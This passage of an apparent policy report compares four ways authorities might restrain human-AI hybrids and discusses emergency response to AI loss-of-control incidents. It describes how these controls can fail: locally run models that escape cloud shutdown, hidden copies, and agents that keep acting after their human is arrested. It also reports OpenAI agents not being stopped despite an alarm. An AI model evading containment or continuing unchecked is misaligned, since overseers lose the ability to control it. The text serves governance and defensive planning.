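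### Four means of restraint

Authorities can try to restrain a hybrid by withdrawing a cloud service, recalling a device, prosecuting a person or dissolving an organisation. The effect of each measure varies greatly with the type of hybrid.

| Means | Person with an implant | Person with an agent | Organisation run with AI | Emulated or enhanced mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a cloud service | Works if the implant needs outside computers, but may injure the patient | Fast, if a company runs the model | Fast, but may interrupt essential work | Can stop an emulation on rented computers, but not an enhanced brain |
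| Recall a device | Can stop new sales, but removal needs surgery | Little use, since ordinary computers will do | Police can seize computers if they find them | Can stop an emulation if no copies exist elsewhere |
| Prosecute a person | Possible after a crime | Possible, but the agent may keep running | Difficult if nobody clearly made the decision | Possible for an enhanced person, unclear for an emulation |
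| Dissolve an organisation | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible but slow, and members can regroup | Applies only to a company that runs or owns it |

Withdrawing a cloud service is the most promising of these options when the hybrid is a person using an AI agent. The company that runs the model can close the account within minutes, without detaining the user or interfering with their body.

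The user may still have a legal objection. In 2017, the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from many social media sites, because it restricted too much lawful speech. For the same reason, a court might reject a lifetime ban on using any AI. A temporary order against one dangerous model would be easier to defend.

The cloud method fails if the model runs on the user's own machine. The developer has no account to close and cannot recall the downloaded file. The police would have to find the computer, get permission to search it and seize every copy, because the user could start again with any copy they missed. If a user had hidden three copies and the police had an independent 80% chance of finding each, they would have about a 51% chance (0.8^3) of finding all three.

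People who lose a cloud service can also switch to a downloadable model, much as Hugging Face's staff did when commercial models refused to help them. Criminals could keep such a model ready in case they lose access.

Authorities can still exert some control over local models. Large ones need powerful chips, which are harder to hide than a file, and the chip locks that Aguirre proposes could let authorities disable some of those chips remotely. A hybrid that had to switch to a smaller model might become less capable. But these measures work poorly against a model that runs on an ordinary laptop.

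Prosecution targets the human in a hybrid, who, unlike the AI, cannot be copied, and prison is in effect a box for that person. But prosecution usually comes after the harm, and a trial can take months or years. AI agents can act much faster, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An arrest can be quicker than a trial, but an agent with its own access to money and computers could continue without the person.

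Dissolving an organisation has a similar weakness. A court can take away its legal status and assets, but former members may found another company and run the same models. The order would be more effective if the court also seized the computers and barred the people responsible from running a new company.

### Responding to an emergency

All four means require somebody to notice the danger and have the authority to act quickly. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies were not ready to do this. They had no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models that anyone can download were even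 harder to monitor, since people could change them without oversight.

The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and warning signs, and that governments consider making companies report incidents. Developers should decide in advance who must act on a warning, practise the response, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A hybrid may have such resources from the start through its human members.

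OpenAI's failure to stop its agents in June 2026, almost a year after the report appeared, illustrates the missing threshold. Staff saw an alarm, but no rule required them to end the test. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alarms partly fills this gap, but it applies only to OpenAI's own activities and gives the authorities no power over customers or other developers.

Hybrids are also hard to classify under the report's definition of a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. If a person willingly approves everything an AI does, it may be unclear whether oversight has failed or the two are committing an ordinary crime together. Responders could lose valuable time if an emergency plan required them to settle that question first.

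Governments could avoid this problem by basing emergency powers on the danger, regardless of whether the person or the AI caused it. For example, a law could let a judge suspend a cloud model's access to a customer's accounts immediately and hear the customer's objections within a few days. Courts already freeze bank accounts in roughly this way. For an implant, the order would have to preserve any function the patient needed to stay safe. An order against a device like Leggett's would have to let it keep warning her about seizures.
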